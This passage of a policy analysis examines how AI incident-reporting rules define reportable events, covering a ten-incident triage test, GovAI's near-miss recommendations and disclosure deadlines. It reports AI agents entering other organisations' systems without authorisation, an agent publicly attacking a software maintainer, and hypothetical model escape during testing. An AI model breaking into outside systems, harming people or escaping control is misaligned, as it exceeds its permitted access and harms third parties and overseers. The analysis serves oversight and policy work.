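| Escalate | The 2025 espionage campaign; sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; websites that planted Russian propaganda in chatbots' training data |
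| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an agent's public attack on a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

Without the fourth and eighth criteria, the procedure would probably have missed five of the seven incidents it caught. SB 53 has no equivalent of either. Grok's users produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, and these reached the escalation level only when assessed as a group. At Moltbook, researchers obtained 1.5 million tokens that programs use to log in, in less than three minutes. Little harm followed, so only the near-miss criterion covered the incident.

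The cases were discarded for different reasons. In the school shooting, the AI system could have provided a warning but did not cause the attack, so it makes sense to leave the case to a separate rule about when companies must contact the police. Discarding the ricin plot is more worrying, because it was excluded when nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, which is often true early in the investigation of real AI incidents too. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face could not identify the model behind its breach. A procedure that discards unconfirmed cases should include a way to reopen them.

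Some results also don't clearly fit the criteria. The paper reports that the espionage campaign triggered immediate escalation, although none of the three events in criterion 3 clearly covers people using a model to spy. The paper lists the agent that attacked the maintainer under "loss of control", but that incident triggered only an alert. An assessor would need a more precise definition of loss of control to classify the Hugging Face breach.

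For each incident, Gomez and colleagues also varied facts such as the number of countries affected or the data available from the developer, to find when the result would change. They describe these variations only in general terms, so a reader cannot tell which of the ten results would have changed if the facts were slightly different.

The test is better at exposing weak points in the criteria than at showing how reliable they are. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents to cover particular areas of risk, applied criteria they had written themselves, and acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They had no independent set of right answers for calculating how many incidents the procedure missed, and no large set of trivial events for estimating how often it would escalate needlessly. Ten cases are also too few to establish reliability. A procedure that gave the wrong answer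 for a quarter of all incidents would still have about a 5.6% chance (0.75 to the power of 10) of getting ten random ones right. A perfect score would therefore give little reassurance to an authority that expected hundreds of reports.

### Near misses and internal use

Two of the seven recommendations in GovAI's policy brief of September 2026 would change the definition of a reportable event. They would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

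The second change would have the most effect in Europe, where it would settle the argument over testing. California's law already covers internal use, since its reporting form includes a question about it. The obstacle there was the lack of an injury. Covering tests would also probably add few reports, at least for completed break-ins. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found three cases, or about one in 47,000 runs, in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx.

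Near misses are harder to define because an event can only be a near miss of a particular harm. If California added "or a near miss" to SB 53 and changed nothing else, that harm would still be death, injury or catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach did not obviously come close to killing anyone, so OpenAI could argue that it was not a near miss. The recommendation works better if legislators first make unauthorised entry into an outside system reportable in itself. The breach would then count as an incident, and an attempted entry that failed only by luck would count as a near miss.

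The number of reports also depends on whether a definition covers blocked attempts. If an agent had tried a blocked connection in one of every 100 of Anthropic's 140,000 runs, a duty to report every blocked attempt would have produced 1,400 reports in addition to those for the three break-ins. Category F of the Moran bill sensibly covers only serious events that luck or an outsider prevented, which excludes attempts stopped by a firewall working as planned.

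GovAI also recommends making agents easier to trace to their developers and specifying in law which data developers must preserve. Both changes would make any definition easier to apply. With reliable tracing, Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI's agents from its own logs, and a test based on who instructed an agent would depend less on the developer's account.

### The demand for immediate disclosure

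The White House's AI task force has demanded that companies disclose incidents immediately. This is stricter than any state deadline, but a demand for speed does not by itself define what companies must disclose or when the reporting period begins. For OpenAI, "immediately" could have meant late May, when one team first noticed trouble, or 20 July, when staff connected the events to Hugging Face.

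A company that wants to be certain will choose the later date. OpenAI did something similar in Australia, where it finished its internal investigation before telling the government. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A workable requirement would start the reporting period at reasonable suspicion, as the Moran bill does, and allow for mistakes in early reports. SB 53 already lets a developer file an amended report when it learns more.

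A federal definition could also change reporting in California. Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then follow the federal standard instead. The American guidance on control incidents would probably not qualify at present, because it is voluntary. It is less clear whether the Moran bill would. It covers far more kinds of behaviour than SB 53 but exempts some evaluations, so if a model's escape during a test injured somebody, the incident could be reportable under California's law but exempt under the bill.
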